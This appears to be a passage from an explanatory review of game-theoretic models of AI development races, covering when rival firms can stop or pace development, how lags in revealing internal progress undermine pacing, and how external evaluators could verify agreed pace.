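Two rational firms can try to stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With a shared date, each firm is tempted to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Stopping first is riskier, because the firm gives up its position before it knows whether its rival will follow. The table uses the example with a risk of 100% a year and an average detection time of two years (own calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas).

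| Each firm's belief that its rival is rational | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and an endless race between them becomes unlikely |

If each firm believes there is a 50% chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These firms need little trust because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Firms need more trust when the technology is less dangerous. If the risk is 20% a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 15%, and its rival's progress lowers it by 10%, then every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm believes there is at least a 36% chance that its rival is rational (own calculation).

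Faster detection can sometimes make stopping harder. If firms in the first example put the chance of a rational rival at about 8%, they can stop together at a known date when detection takes more than 2.3 years on average. With faster detection, a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation, so neither keeps to the date, and both race until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about seven months. If the firms put the chance of a rational rival above about 12%, there is no intermediate range of detection times in which both keep racing (own working).

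### A lag in revealing internal progress

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can't restart once they have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh remove this restriction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, slower than the fastest speed of development. The danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms that "pace" advance no faster than safety research, while firms that race go as fast as they can.

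If one firm speeds up, the other can respond by racing too. This threat gives both a reason to keep to the slower pace, provided that they do better when both go slowly than when both race.

Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 40% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 30%. The interest rate is 20%, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 5% a year, two level firms can't sustain pacing indefinitely, because either would do better by racing. Between 5% and 20%, pacing and racing are both possible equilibria. Above 20%, pacing remains possible, but always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader whose rival always races does better to slow down for a while (own calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's conditions).

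Secret racing is more attractive when rivals learn of internal progress only after a lag. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a new system only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag of L. A firm that secretly races for that long gets ahead by (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. If both firms then race at full speed, the first keeps this lead until a disaster occurs. The table shows how long the lag can be before pacing fails in the example above (own working).

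| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety research | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% a year | About 5 months |
| 10% a year | 2.4 years |
| 15% a year | 5.9 years |
| 20% a year or more | No limit |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the danger is very high, a firm wouldn't want to race even if it could do so secretly.

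In this version of the model, new systems earn nothing and pose no danger until deployment, so it leaves out accidents inside a company. Fudenberg and Koh cite a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If undeployed systems are dangerous, a long lag hides the danger as well as the lead.

### Why openness helps in some models and not in others

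These results conflict less than they seem to, because different information is hidden in each model. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn each other's position before making a single choice, so a team that learns its rival is close can use this only to decide how much safety to give up. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, hidden progress similarly slows the race to file a patent. In the pacing model, firms keep observing each other and can change speed, so a firm has less reason to speed up if it knows its rival will notice.

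| What is hidden | Can a side respond or change course? | Effect of revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's capability before the race | No | More danger between bitter rivals with widely varying capabilities, but less in some milder races |
| Whether the rival has stopped | It can respond by stopping, but no one can restart | Usually makes stopping easier, except at some low levels of trust |
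| The rival's recent internal progress | Yes, at any time | Makes pacing easier to sustain, unless the danger is too low for it to be worthwhile |

A side needs to trust its rival more when it cannot reverse its own restraint. If a firm stops for good and its rival continues, it cannot recover its position or punish the rival. A firm that can restart risks only the ground it loses before it notices that its rival is still racing. But the ability to restart also makes a promise to stop less reliable. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming might support an earlier stop, but it might also keep both firms racing beyond the limit that applies when stopping is permanent.

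### Pacing by AI developers

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to pace frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

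Companies that want to pace their development could let outsiders check their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator" such as METR could track a company's internal research before deployment, which would shorten or remove the delay before rivals learn of its progress.

Evaluators would help sustain pacing only if rivals learned of the evaluators' findings soon enough to respond. The companies would also need to agree on a pace, because admitting evaluators doesn't limit how fast a company develops its systems. If evaluators reported each company's exact capabilities, close rivals could learn that they were level, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing this makes bitter rivals cut corners. Evaluators could instead report only whether a company had exceeded the agreed pace, which is all its rivals would need to know to respond.
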